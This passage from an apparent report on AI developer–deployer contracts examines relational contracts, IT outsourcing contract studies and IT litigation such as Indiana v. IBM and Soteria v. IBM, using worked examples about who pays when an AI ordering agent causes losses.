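Companies often don't enforce or renegotiate a clause even when they could. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 business people and lawyers, mostly about manufacturing in Wisconsin, and found that companies frequently settled disputes without referring to the contract. One purchasing agent said that people who hope to keep trading with each other phone about a problem instead of quoting clauses.

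Under contract law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its expenses so far plus its lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept that. Many companies had no agreed terms to refer to anyway. One packaging manufacturer checked its orders on sample days from 1953 to 1956 and found that about 60% to 75% had no terms agreed with the customer or no binding contract.

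Sellers kept their word because they wanted repeat orders, and buyers kept theirs because they might need a favour in the next shortage. Some buyers graded their suppliers and sent the report cards to the suppliers' top managers. Lawsuits were more likely once the two sides had no relationship left to protect, for example after a car manufacturer had cancelled a dealer's franchise.

Macaulay warned that the sample might be badly biased. The manufacturers also had advantages that AI companies lack. Buyers could test most products against a specification and order the same part from two suppliers, and both sides knew the customs of their trade. A deployer can test a model too, but the tests will miss rare failures, and the trade in AI agents is too new to have many settled customs.

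### Informal promises and vague clauses

In economics, a *relational contract* is an understanding that both sides keep because they value their future dealings, without a court to enforce it. Its terms can still be precise. For example, a developer might promise a deployer in writing to pay 30% of any loss an update causes, while stating that the promise is not legally binding. That promise is more precise than a signed, enforceable duty to take "reasonable care". *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) avoids the term "implicit contract" because it suggests vagueness, when in practice the parties often need to understand their promises clearly.

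A relational contract does not need a court to enforce it, so it can also depend on facts that the parties can observe but could not prove in court, such as whether an update caused a loss.

The term comes from the American law professor Ian Macneil, who used it more broadly. Kay explains in *Think before you tear up an unwritten contract* that the meaning of a contract often depends on the social context in which people make it and carry it out. Frydlinger and Hart (2023) write in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness* that Macneil thought norms such as reciprocity and solidarity matter more as a business relationship becomes longer and more complex. Economists usually ask the narrower question of whether a purely selfish company would still keep its promise.

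### When a promise holds

Suppose the developer in the ordering-agent case has informally promised to pay a fair share of any loss from an update, even above its liability cap. After the wholesaler's $4 million loss, both companies agree that a fair share would be $900,000 more than the contract requires. The developer can refuse to pay the extra $900,000, but the deployer will then never trust it again.

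The relationship earns the developer $150,000 a year more than it could earn without the deployer's trust. Let *d* be the value today of a dollar due next year. Keeping the relationship is then worth $150,000 × d for next year, $150,000 × d² for the year after, and so on. These amounts add up to d/(1 − d) times $150,000, so the promise holds if

gain from breaking the promise ≤ d/(1 − d) × yearly value of the relationship

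If d is 0.9, the right-hand side is nine times $150,000, or $1.35 million, so the developer pays the $900,000. Baker and colleagues write the same condition with an interest rate *r*, replacing d/(1 − d) with 1/r. A d of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11%.

The result changes if the relationship might end for an unrelated reason, such as the deployer closing its product. A 30% chance of this each year reduces d from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

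| Yearly chance that the relationship ends | d | Most the developer would pay to keep it | Does it pay the $900,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | $1,350,000 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.855 | About $884,000 | No |
| 10% | 0.81 | About $639,000 | No |
| 30% | 0.63 | About $255,000 | No |

The promise fails once the yearly chance that the relationship will end reaches about 5%, so even a fairly stable relationship may not support it. A promise to share a $100,000 loss would hold even at a 30% chance. Informal promises therefore work best for small, frequent losses, and companies should put their agreements about very large losses in writing. A large accident can also make the relationship less valuable, because the deployer may lose customers or go out of business just when it asks the developer to pay.

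The companies can strengthen a promise by changing the fee. Suppose the relationship has a 10% chance of ending, and the deployer pays an extra $65,000 a year for as long as the developer keeps its word. The developer then has $215,000 a year to lose and would pay up to about $917,000 to keep its promise. Because a fee can move value from one side to the other, Baker and colleagues compare both sides' combined temptation to break their promises with the combined value of the relationship. Jonathan Levin does the same in *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003).

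Baker and colleagues' main result is that ownership affects how tempting it is to break a promise. Suppose a deployer promises a developer an $80,000 bonus for tuning a model well. A well-tuned model is worth $200,000 to the deployer and a badly tuned one $100,000, while another customer would pay $60,000 for either. If the deployer owns the model, it can keep the model without paying the bonus, so the whole $80,000 depends on trust.

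If the developer owns the model, a deployer that breaks its promise must still buy it. With equal bargaining power, the price is halfway between the model's value to the deployer and its value elsewhere. That price is $130,000 for the well-tuned model and $80,000 for the other, so bargaining alone gives the developer $50,000 more for good work, and only the remaining $30,000 depends on trust. Developer ownership helps less if the price other customers would pay varies widely, because the developer may then earn more by ignoring the agreed payment and bargaining again.

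### What AI markets do to the future

Models have short lives; Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and retired it 14 months later. By comparison, *Choosing Procurement Contracts To Facilitate Self-Enforcement* (Shi and Susarla, 2009) studied a set of IT outsourcing deals in which the median contract lasted 48 months. A deployer can stay with the same developer through several models, so a short model life does not by itself make d low. But the deployer has to test a new model after each retirement anyway, which makes it a convenient time to try a competitor's.

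A developer has more reason to keep its word if it expects the relationship to become more valuable. If the relationship's yearly value were expected to grow by 45% a year indefinitely, the developer would keep its $900,000 promise even with a 30% chance each year that the relationship would end. Few companies can count on growth like that for long, but expecting it for several years still strengthens the incentive.

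The effect of switching costs is less clear. The Pentagon was still moving classified work off Claude more than six months after the order to stop using it. When leaving takes that long, the relationship is likely to last, but the deployer's threat to leave is also weaker. Shi and Susarla point out that an IT vendor may deliberately keep its system opaque, or use proprietary technology, to make it harder for other vendors to take over the work. A deployer that wants its developer to keep informal promises should therefore keep its own test results and make sure its product can run on at least one other model.

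Only a few companies train the most capable models, and each sells to many deployers. One deployer's business may matter little to a developer that can sell the same computing capacity to others. The yearly value in the formula counts only what the developer would lose, so it could be far below the $1 million licence fee. Baker and colleagues also show that a fairly good alternative can prevent a better relational contract, because a party that breaks its promise can fall back on that alternative. In AI, the alternative is often the developer's standard service, which it can keep selling to a disappointed deployer.

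Reputation can make up for some of this. At a 30% chance of an ending, losing one customer costs the developer about $255,000, so it would keep the promise if breaking it drove away four similar customers. Those customers would have to hear about the broken promise, and a confidential settlement may prevent that.

The deployer must also notice that the developer has broken its promise. Suppose the developer can blame the deployer's software for the loss and be believed half the time. Refusing to pay then costs the developer only $675,000 on average, even with no risk that the relationship ends for unrelated reasons, and that is too little to make it keep its promise. Shared logs are therefore useful even to companies that never plan to go to court.

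A developer may also hide how little it needs the relationship. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) analyses a case where only the party promising payment knows how good its alternatives are. If that party also has the bargaining power, it wants to make its alternatives look worse than they are, so that the other party works hard for payments that may never come. A deployer should be sceptical when a developer with thousands of customers calls the deployer an essential partner.

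### Agreements to learn about each other

Companies can use an enforceable contract to make an informal relationship more valuable. Gilson, Sabel and Scott call this *braiding* enforceable and unenforceable obligations in *Contracting for Innovation* (2009). They observe that manufacturers were increasingly buying parts they had once made themselves, because no company could keep up with every technology its products needed. The buyer and supplier often could not say at signing what the new part would be, so their contract set up a formal process for working together and exchanging sensitive information, without necessarily obliging either side to buy or sell anything.

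As the companies work together, each learns what the other can do and how far to trust it. Each would have to learn this again with a new partner, so switching becomes expensive for both. Lock-in usually encourages hold-up because only one side has invested, and the other can use that dependence to demand better terms. Gilson and colleagues argue that when both sides invest in knowledge about each other, neither can easily exploit the other.

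Ordinary access to an AI model is different, because the deployer's product sends requests through a standard interface and the two companies may never talk. To form a braided agreement, the developer and deployer of the ordering agent could contract to test each update together and exchange incident records every month, while leaving renewal and loss-sharing to goodwill. If this doubled the yearly value of the relationship to $300,000 and cut the chance of it ending from 30% to 15%, the developer would pay up to about $977,000 to keep the relationship, so the $900,000 promise would hold again.

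Joint testing takes skilled staff, so a developer can offer it to only some of its customers. The evidence for braiding is also limited. Gilson and colleagues use three contracts to frame their theory and say the contracts do not prove it. *The Private Order of Innovation Networks*, a later response to their work, notes that groups of innovating companies often seem too varied and change too quickly for informal constraints to take hold easily. This is likely to be a problem in AI, where a deployer may combine models and tools from several suppliers and replace one of them every few months.

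### Fairness written into the contract

Frydlinger and Hart propose putting broad principles into the enforceable contract itself. The companies commit to loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity, and agree to meet regularly to apply them. They also keep ordinary terms such as prices, indemnities and limits on liability.

The theory builds on Hart and Moore's idea that people who feel cheated respond by shading, or cooperating less well. Suppose an unexpected loss of $900,000 falls on the deployer, and the contract does not settle who pays. Without principles, the developer thinks it should pay nothing and the deployer thinks the developer should pay everything. If the deployer shades by 25 cents for each dollar it feels cheated of, the developer's refusal to pay costs the developer $225,000. With principles, the developer might think it fair to pay 30% of the loss, while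 the deployer thinks the developer should pay 70%. The developer then pays $270,000, which is $360,000 less than the deployer thinks fair, and shading costs the developer $90,000.

The model assumes that the principles make each side give more weight to the other's interests, so it cannot show that they do. The evidence comes from cases. The most detailed concerns the health authority on Vancouver Island in Canada, which in 2008 hired South Island Hospitalists, a group of doctors, to treat patients in two hospitals. The contract fixed the number of paid hours and allowed adjustments, but it was unclear when. As family doctors treated fewer of their own patients in hospital, the group's workload grew. The authority turned down the group's repeated requests for more hours. Some of the doctors eventually refused to take responsibility for admitting emergency patients, and in 2015 the administration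 temporarily suspended some doctors' hospital privileges.

The two sides started work on a new kind of contract in 2016 and signed it in July 2018. It did not mention pandemics. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the hospitals sent home patients who were less seriously ill, and the number of patients fell by 60%, although those who remained were sicker. The doctors agreed to a new schedule with fewer paid hours, which kept all of them employed. Jean Maskey, one of the doctors, told Frydlinger and Hart that the principles are "at the root of why our relationship is no longer contentious".

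The case also shows a limit of the self-enforcement condition. In 2010 the authority and the doctors had good reason to expect many more years together, yet they fought until 2016. The prospect of valuable future business makes cooperation possible, but the parties still need to agree on what counts as cooperating. Frydlinger and Hart add that the usual models of repeated dealings leave out anger, and they think anger explains why the dispute lasted so long.

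The change of contract also brought long discussions and regular meetings, which could have helped even without the principles. Frydlinger and Hart acknowledge this and warn against drawing strong conclusions from a few cases. Frydlinger is a lawyer who advises companies on such contracts, though he did not work on this one. It would be useful to know how many companies adopted the principles and still fell out.

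They argue that if the contract includes the principles, new managers cannot easily dismiss them as their predecessors' private understanding, and few companies will openly ignore a promise that might lead to an expensive lawsuit. Courts may also take the principles into account when they interpret a duty of good faith. But an opportunistic company could threaten to sue over a vague word such as "equity" to extract a concession. An AI contract would be safer with an example added to each principle, such as "honesty includes telling the deployer about a failed test within a week".

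### Small customers, secrecy and outsiders

The prospect of future business gives little protection to a customer who brings the deployer little profit. If a shop brings the deployer $500 a year in profit and d is 0.9, the deployer would pay at most $4,500 to keep the shop's business. Macaulay found a similar imbalance in the car industry, where manufacturers drafted agreements that gave their suppliers few or no legal rights. A shop with no influence over the deployer needs written terms or legal protection more than a large customer does, but is less able to negotiate for them.

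Companies that cooperate closely may also keep accidents secret. A deployer that values its relationship with the developer at $150,000 a year would give up as much as $1.35 million to protect it. It may say nothing about a dangerous fault, even though other deployers need to know. Their contract can require them to report incidents, but companies on good terms can agree to ignore that duty. A duty owed to somebody else, such as a regulator or an insurer, is harder to waive.

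The wholesaler in the ordering-agent case has no future business that it could withhold from the developer or the deployer. If the developer keeps its promise, it pays the $900,000 to the deployer, which helps the wholesaler only if the deployer could not otherwise have paid the wholesaler's claim in full. The two companies' loyalty to each other may even hurt the wholesaler, because they can cooperate to resist the claim. A large wholesaler might put pressure on them by refusing all orders from the agent, but a small one would have to rely on the courts.

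## What studies of IT outsourcing contracts found

For decades, companies have paid outside vendors to build and run their IT systems, and researchers have collected hundreds of the contracts. These contracts provide a rough test of the theories about detailed terms, renegotiation and future business.

### How close outsourcing is to AI

An outsourcing client has several of the same problems as a deployer. Technology changes during the contract, so the client often needs features that nobody listed at signing. The client also comes to depend on a vendor that knows its systems. When a project goes wrong, it can be hard to prove whose fault it was. *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1* (Olken, 2008) explains that nobody knows how difficult a custom software project is until the work starts, and that each side can then blame the other for delays.

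IT outsourcing also differs greatly from AI deployment. Vendors usually adapt their work to one client and negotiate the terms with it, whereas most deployers accept a developer's standard contract. Outsourced work is done by people, who can ask what the client meant. One contract that Shi and Susarla studied, between the brewer Coors and the IT company EDS, required each side to name a project executive with day-to-day authority. A deployer that uses a model over the internet may have no comparable contact. Outsourced systems also change more slowly, whereas an update to an AI model can add new abilities, such as operating other companies' websites.

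Most of the contracts in these studies date from 1992 to 2005. The studies are a better guide for a large deployer negotiating a custom agreement than for a shop that accepts standard terms online.

### What the parties wrote down

Chen and Bharadwaj (2009), in *An Empirical Analysis of Contract Structures in IT Outsourcing*, coded 112 contracts from 1993 to 2003. The contracts came from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires companies to publish contracts likely to matter to investors. Chen and Bharadwaj sorted the provisions into four groups (monitoring, disputes, property rights and contingencies) and found good support for their main hypotheses about how a deal's risks and the parties' relationship affect these provisions.

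In *Contract Design Choices and the Balance of Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Transaction Costs* (2016), Benaroch, Lichtenstein and Fink point out that this coding scheme came from a close reading of only three contracts, and that just 41% of the sample concerned software development. Their own study covers 210 software development contracts that one large European bank signed with 54 vendors from 2000 to 2003. The average contract was worth about $337,000 and lasted 192 days.

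| Provision | Share of the bank's contracts |
|---|---|
| Warranty after completion | 76% |
| Deadline for the customer's acceptance test | 75% |
| Project milestones | 67% |
| Penalty for breaching confidentiality or data protection, or for hiring the bank's staff | 63% |
| Regular meetings | 27% |
| Third party holds the source code in case the vendor closes | 11% |
| Procedure for changing the requirements | 11% |

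The last figure is surprisingly low, given that requirements change in nearly all software projects. A *time-and-materials* contract, a form of cost-plus that pays the vendor for the hours it works, can accommodate changes without a change clause. But 128 of the 210 contracts had a fixed price, and only about 23 of the 210 had a change procedure, so at least 105 fixed-price contracts had none. The bank and its vendors presumably dealt with many changes informally, as Macaulay's manufacturers did.

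Benaroch and colleagues used a bank's IT outsourcing contracts to study how companies trade the cost of planning and drafting before signing against the cost of supervision, disputes and changes afterwards. Contracts for complex projects had more safeguards, such as warranties, and more provisions for coordinating the work, but fewer change procedures, probably because a complex project can go wrong in too many ways to list. Contracts for uncertain projects had more provisions for coordination and change, but this link weakened once the analysis accounted for time-and-materials payment. The bank could apparently deal with uncertainty either by writing more provisions or by paying for the vendor's time.

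The finding that links uncertainty to change procedures is fragile. Benaroch and colleagues inferred uncertainty from whether a contract stated the project's business objectives and technical outcomes, which a drafter might omit for other reasons. Their description of the scoring also seems reversed, since it gives contracts without these statements the lower uncertainty score. When they excluded one dominant vendor, the link was no longer statistically significant. All the contracts came from one bank, and one research assistant coded them. Counting provisions also ignores their strength, so a one-week warranty counts as much as a two-year one.

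### Rights to change, leave and extend

Susarla (2012), in *Contractual Flexibility, Rent Seeking, and Renegotiation Design*, studied 141 outsourcing contracts to find out which rights went with amendments that benefited both sides. Such amendments were more likely if the contract had any of the following:

- flexibility provisions, such as a right to propose new terms or prices
- a right to end the contract without having to prove a breach (*termination for convenience*)
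- a right for the vendor to reuse what it learned on other work

The theory of hold-up suggests why the last two might help. A client that can leave is harder to exploit, and a vendor that can use its knowledge elsewhere loses less if the client leaves. In the ordering-agent case, testing leaves the developer $70,000 a year worse off once the deployer has restricted permissions. If the developer may reuse the tests for other customers, and that reuse is worth at least $70,000 a year, the developer has reason to test even if the deployer contributes nothing.

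Susarla used SEC filings, press releases and business reports. According to Bhattacharya's course summary, *Susarla et al 2012*, the study estimated the probability of a beneficial amendment, compared with completing the contract without renegotiation. Susarla reports that the results held up after checks on whether parties who expected changes wrote more flexible contracts and whether the sample was unusual. It is still difficult to tell from public documents whether an amendment was good for both sides, because a client with no practical alternative may agree to a higher price and describe the new deal politely in a press release.

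An extension option may also help. *Contractual Provisions to Mitigate Holdup* (Susarla, Subramanyam and Karhade, 2010) examined whether detail, duration and extension terms reduce hold-up. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010), the study covered 103 US contracts from 1992 to 2005. Contracts for complex tasks tended to cover a shorter period and include an option to extend. This lets the client reconsider early while giving the vendor a reason to invest in the relationship. Contracts that had extension clauses or were very detailed were more likely to be renewed.

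Renewal is a weak measure of success, because a client may also renew when it is too dependent on the vendor to leave. An extension clause also makes renewal easier, whether or not the vendor has behaved well. By contrast, *Contract Duration and Extensibility* (Karhade, Subramanyam and Susarla, 2005), an earlier working paper by the same team, found that technological uncertainty went with longer contracts, and that companies wrote extension options for highly programmable tasks, meaning work that is easy to set out in advance. Complexity and uncertainty are different, but the two papers together give no simple rule about how long a contract should last.

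An extension option in an AI contract should cover the successor model and give the deployer time to test it, because another year of access is worth little if the developer retires the model in the meantime.

More recent theory also supports leaving room for later changes. *Auctioning IT Contracts with Renegotiable Scope* models a client that auctions a fixed-price contract and may later renegotiate to extend it. The client may gain by inviting renegotiation, because the prospect of more work encourages the vendor to invest in ways the contract cannot require. This works best if the vendor has strong bargaining power and quality is fairly predictable. A deployer could apply this by starting with an agent that drafts orders for approval, then negotiating wider permissions once it performs well. But the quality of a new AI agent is often hard to predict, which weakens the case for this approach.

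### Reputation and the cost of overruns

Banerjee and Duflo's *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting* (2000) comes closest to addressing who pays when something unexpected happens. They collected data on 230 custom software projects by 125 Indian firms, including how much of any cost overrun the software firm paid.

Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for overruns, so it will want a vendor it can trust. Banerjee and Duflo therefore expected older firms, and firms working for a repeat client or their own parent company, to get more of these contracts. They found that both the original contract and the outcome after renegotiation varied with characteristics that plausibly reflect reputation, so the written terms alone did not determine who paid.

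The data came from a survey of the software firms, so any figures on who caused an overrun depend on one side's account. The data also included no direct measure of reputation. An older firm may have a better reputation, but it may also have more experience estimating costs.

Shi and Susarla studied past dealings and expected future business in 149 contracts from SEC filings between 1998 and 2005. About 60% of the contracts were fixed-price. The parties had worked together before in about 49% of them and expected to do so again in 53%. A previous relationship raised the estimated probability of a cost-plus contract by 60%, and expected future business also raised it.

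The form of payment also depended on the kind of reputation a vendor had. A vendor that had amicably amended an earlier contract with the client was 45% more likely to get a fixed-price contract. One with a record of cutting costs was 20% more likely to get a cost-plus contract, although this evidence was weaker. Both results fit the theory that a good reputation offsets the weakness of each form of payment. A client can risk a fixed price if it trusts the vendor not to overcharge for changes, and cost-plus if it trusts the vendor not to run up the bill.

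Shi and Susarla also conclude that complexity no longer affects the choice of payment when the parties expect future business. Their evidence is weak. They tested whether future business changes the effect of complexity and found no statistically significant difference. This result leaves open whether the effect disappears, because the data may be too limited to detect a change.

These results suggest that a new AI developer might have to accept more of the risk to win customers. However, bargaining power can outweigh reputation, so a well-known developer that many deployers depend on can refuse to pay for unforeseen losses and still find buyers.

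### Does trust replace detailed terms?

Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, surveyed senior managers about how their companies bought information services. Companies with customised contracts also tended to have close working relationships with their suppliers, and the combination was associated with better results. If trust made detailed terms unnecessary, companies that had worked together for years should have written shorter contracts instead.

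In WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*, Zenger explains that writing down whatever can be written down reduces how much trust the parties need, which makes it easier for them to trust each other about the rest. He adds that managers may call contracts unimportant because their relationship is already established, even if the contract was vital at the beginning. This may also apply to some of the business people Macaulay interviewed. But a weakness of surveys is that a manager who is happy with a deal may rate the contract, the relationship and the results highly.

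Argyres, Bercovitz and Mayer (2007), in *Complementarity and Evolution of Contractual Provisions*, analysed 386 contracts of an IT services company they call Compustar. As the company and a customer signed more contracts together, they tended to plan for more contingencies. Contracts with more detailed task descriptions also tended to include more contingency planning, perhaps because working on the task description reveals gaps in the contingency planning, and vice versa.

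Contracts in these studies show how parties can plan for changes they cannot describe in advance. A 1995 contract required a written request for any change, stating its effect on the price and deadline, and barred work on the change until both sides had approved it. Another contract required the companies to choose jointly between alternatives if the software needed restructuring, and to record each change and the reason for it. A deployer could ask for a similar record with every model update.

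Benaroch and colleagues found the opposite pattern at the European bank, where vendors with more business from the bank had fewer provisions for coordination and change. They suggest that experience makes standard safeguards easy to reuse, while trust reduces the need to draft terms specific to each project. This does not fully explain the conflict, because both studies looked at planning for contingencies. The findings may also differ because one study sampled a vendor's contracts and the other a customer's. Compustar could reuse what it learned from one customer with others, whereas the bank dealt with many vendors, each with its own way of working.

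*Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms* examined 52 contracts for joint technology development and found that companies that made frequent deals wrote more detailed terms and were more likely to include penalties. This was true whether they dealt with the same partner or different ones, so practice at drafting may matter more than trust in a particular partner. By contrast, *Hybrid Relational-Contractual Governance for Business Process Outsourcing* (Rai, Keil and colleagues, 2012) found that trust could substitute for written terms on activities, goals and flexibility.

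The evidence does not justify leaving out important terms when the parties get on well, and it gives little support to the fear that a detailed contract spoils a relationship. A deployer that trusts its developer might reasonably spend less effort on terms about meeting schedules and progress reports, but a term on who pays for a large loss matters most when trust has failed.

### How companies' choices distort the results

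Companies choose contracts to suit their projects, so simply comparing dispute rates can mislead readers about what the contracts achieve. In a hypothetical set of 100 easy and 100 hard projects, detailed terms halve the chance of a dispute, from 10% to 5% on easy projects and from 60% to 30% on hard ones. If companies write detailed terms for 20 of the easy projects and 80 of the hard ones, the expected dispute rate is 25% for projects with detailed terms and 20% for those without.

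| Projects | Disputes with detailed terms | Disputes with brief terms |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 in 20 | 8 in 80 |
| Hard | 24 in 80 | 12 in 20 |
| All | 25 in 100 | 20 in 100 |

Detailed contracts halve the risk of a dispute on every project, but they have more disputes overall because they are used more often for difficult projects. Researchers can correct for difficulty if they can measure it, but the parties often know about risks that aren't in any document.

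Benaroch and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of payment terms on a contract's other provisions by using project size, because larger projects were more likely to use time-and-materials payment. This method requires that size affect the other provisions only through the form of payment. That is doubtful, since a client spending $3 million has more reason to ask for safeguards than one spending $5,000, regardless of how it pays.

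Disclosure is also selective, because companies have considerable discretion over which contracts they file and can keep parts confidential. Shi and Susarla began with about 3,800 filed contracts, most of which were not for IT outsourcing. Screening left 466, and they analysed 149. The studies Susarla co-wrote also use similar data from overlapping years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated samples would be.

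The studies provide reasonable evidence that companies rarely rely only on anticipating events in detail, and that they also use the form of payment, rights to leave or extend the contract, and their experience of each other. There is much less evidence that adding any one of these would improve the outcome, and none of the studies identifies the best way to divide a large unforeseen loss. TermScout's figures on AI contracts do not settle either question, because they record which terms vendors offer but not what happened afterwards. A better study would follow similar deployers through the same model update and compare their precautions, incidents and payments under different terms.

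### Good for both parties, bad for the outsider

Except for Benaroch and colleagues, who do not measure results, the studies measure how contracts turn out for the client and the vendor, using amendments, renewals, overruns or managers' satisfaction. That may be adequate for a late software project, where most of the loss falls on the client, but it is a serious limitation for an AI agent that can damage the business of someone outside the contract.

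Suppose the developer and the deployer in the ordering-agent case have agreed to both precautions, and then amend the contract to drop the $100,000 test. If outsiders recover only half their losses, the two companies together gain $40,000 a year, which they can share, so the amendment could count as a success by Susarla's measure. The wholesaler and other outsiders would bear an extra $60,000 a year in losses they cannot recover.

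## What happened when IT contracts went to court

Unlike the statistical studies, court judgments and official inquiries describe in detail how a deal failed and who paid. Six disputes are especially useful for AI contracts. In each, a client relied on an outside IT company, something happened that the parties had not properly planned for, and a few lines of the contract mattered more than the rest.

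The disputes that courts decide are not a representative sample of IT contract disputes. Most disputes never produce a judgment, because two sides who expect the same result can save legal fees by settling. Suppose a deployer claims $10 million from a developer, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. If both think the deployer has a 40% chance of winning, the deployer should accept anything above $3 million and the developer should pay anything up to $5 million, so they settle. If the deployer thinks its chance is 60% but the developer thinks the deployer's chance is 20%, the deployer wants at least $5 million and the developer will pay at most $3 million, so they go to trial.

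Judges mostly see contracts that the two sides, both well advised, interpret differently. Companies that adapted a contract successfully have nothing to sue over, and many others take their disputes to private arbitration. IBM was the supplier in three of the six cases, and three of the clients were public bodies, whose failures attract unusual attention. We can learn from these cases how a contract term can go wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

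### Indiana v. IBM

Governor Mitch Daniels called Indiana's welfare system the worst in America. On 27 December 2006, the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise it, according to *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (David, 2016), the first of two Indiana Supreme Court opinions in the case. People would apply online or by phone instead of meeting a caseworker, and staff would decide applications centrally instead of in county offices.

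The state's contract with IBM had more than 160 pages, 10 exhibits, 24 schedules and 10 appendices. It measured IBM's work against eight standards, from keeping to the project schedule to satisfying the state. For some failures IBM owed *liquidated damages*, amounts the parties fix in advance as an estimate of the loss. The state could end the contract whenever it judged that doing so was in its interest. It could also terminate for cause if a breach, or a series of smaller breaches taken together, was "material considering this Agreement as a whole".

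Call centre problems and late applications appeared as soon as IBM started in 12 pilot counties, but IBM was still allowed to extend the system to 59 of the state's 92 counties. Then the recession more than doubled unemployment, floods hit the state, and a new health insurance plan attracted far more applicants than officials had predicted. In all, the state expanded IBM's work 11 times.

The parties had planned for some of these events. They assumed in the contract that there would be no serious economic downturn, and IBM could request a *change order*, an agreed amendment to the work or the price, if one occurred. The contract's *force majeure* clause covered events beyond a party's control, such as floods, and required IBM to give notice if one stopped it from performing. IBM requested no change order for the recession and gave no notice about the floods. It did obtain a change order for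 the health plan, and the state paid it for the extra work.

The two sides mostly adapted informally. They paused the expansion after the floods, and in late 2008 the state approved many of IBM's proposed reforms. In October 2008, a senior official gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey. In March 2009, a new head of the state's welfare agency sent IBM a list of 36 problems, and in July the state and IBM agreed on a plan to correct them. By September, applications were still taking too long, and the state decided to move decisions back to local offices. It asked IBM to build this "hybrid" system, but the two sides could not agree on a price. On 15 October 2009, the state announced it was terminating the contract for cause.

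Both sides sued in May 2010, the state for more than $170 million and IBM for more than $52 million. After a six-week trial, the judge found no material breach, partly because the state had received substantial benefits. The Court of Appeals disagreed, finding that the heart of the contract was its stated policy objectives, such as timely decisions on benefits.

The Supreme Court also found a material breach, but by another route. The parties had written their own test, so the courts had to apply that test and not the general one from the common law. David found no single failure serious enough, but held that IBM's many failures were material when read against the agreement as a whole. The court rejected IBM's defences one by one:

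- IBM could not blame the recession or the floods, because it had not used the procedures for dealing with them.
- It could not blame the health plan either, having already accepted more money for the extra applications.
- Paying liquidated damages did not cancel the breaches, because the contract expressly preserved the state's right to terminate.
- Officials' praise in 2008 was weak evidence that the state was satisfied in 2009, especially since IBM's own executives admitted that it had reason not to be.

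The detailed performance measures gave the judges plenty of evidence, but the parties still went to court because the right to terminate depended on a vague standard. Three levels of court applied that standard, or a similar one, in three different ways.

The parties then fought over money until June 2019, almost ten years after the termination. *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (David, 2019) upheld damages of $128 million for the state. The state owed IBM about $49.5 million for equipment it had kept and subcontracts it had taken over, plus a small sum for extra work, so IBM had to pay the difference, about $78.2 million.

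Of the $128 million, $125 million was for the extra cost of moving to the hybrid system. Justice Slaughter dissented on this point. The contract capped *direct damages* (for losses that follow naturally from the breach) at $125 million and *consequential damages* (for more remote losses) at $3 million. Slaughter argued that IBM had never agreed to build the hybrid system, since the state had tried to order it as a change. On that view, the hybrid costs would have fallen under the lower cap, and the state would have ended up owing IBM about $47 million. Slaughter also predicted that future suppliers would avoid the state or charge it more. The argument about the change order is strong. The appeals court had answered it by treating the two systems as essentially the same, although one relied on call centres and the other on local offices.

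### Soteria v. IBM

In June 2015 the insurer CIS General Insurance, later renamed Soteria, hired IBM to supply a new IT system. According to the trial judgment, *CIS General Insurance Ltd v IBM United Kingdom Ltd* (O'Farrell, 2021), the system was to cost £50.2 million to build and an estimated £125.6 million to run for ten years. The contract set dates in April and August 2016 for the home and motor insurance platforms. IBM planned to adapt a subcontractor's product, Insurer Suite, and had warned in its proposal that no supplier in the UK had a complete service ready to deploy.

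The adaptation took much longer than planned. The insurer said the subcontractor had developed the product for the United States and had to rewrite much of it. IBM denied this and blamed the insurer for supplying its requirements late. The insurer and IBM agreed to postpone the first deadline by a month. In 2017 IBM used a contractual right to step into the subcontractor's work, but neither platform went live on time.

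In March 2017 IBM invoiced the insurer for £2.9 million, which it said was due for software licences. The insurer refused to pay because the project had not reached the related milestone. IBM ended the contract in July over the unpaid invoice. O'Farrell ruled that IBM had no right to do so, because the insurer had disputed the invoice within the time the contract allowed, according to the National Law Review's *CIS General Insurance Ltd v. IBM United Kingdom Ltd*.

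By O'Farrell's valuation, the insurer had spent £122 million on a system it never received. But a clause in its contract with IBM excluded liability for "loss of profit, revenue, savings", and O'Farrell held that this covered the wasted spending. In her view, a claim for wasted spending was just another way to measure the profits, revenue and savings the system would have brought. The insurer got about £13 million for IBM's other breaches.

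The Court of Appeal reversed this in April 2022, for five reasons set out in 39 Essex Chambers' *Exclusion of claims for wasted expenditure* (2022). The simplest was that the clause did not mention wasted expenditure, and a party needs clear words to take away such a valuable right. The judges also pointed out that a buyer can prove its spending from invoices and receipts, whereas lost profits depend on guesses about what would have happened. It therefore made commercial sense for the parties to exclude claims for lost profits but still allow claims for wasted spending.

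SCL's *Court of Appeal rules in Soteria v IBM* (2022) reports that the appeal raised the award to £80,574,168. The award remained below £122 million, probably because a separate liability cap applied. IBM had ended the contract over an invoice worth less than 4% of the award, excluding interest and costs.

### BSkyB v. EDS

The broadcaster BSkyB hired the IT company EDS in 2000 to build a customer service system, under a contract that capped EDS's liability at £30 million. The work fell behind schedule, and the two sides revised their agreement in 2001. BSkyB took over the project in 2002 and finished it in 2006, at several times the original budget.

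To win the work, an EDS manager told BSkyB that the company had properly analysed how long the project would take. At the trial, he lost credibility by describing how he had studied for an MBA that he had in fact bought online, and BSkyB's barrister obtained the same degree for a dog. In January 2010 the High Court in London found that EDS had not properly analysed how long the project would take and that the manager knew it.

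The judge rejected several other allegations of deceit but upheld this one. In English law a company cannot limit its liability for lying to obtain a contract, so the £30 million cap did not protect EDS. Its new owner, Hewlett-Packard, settled for £318 million, more than ten times the cap.

### Queensland's payroll settlement

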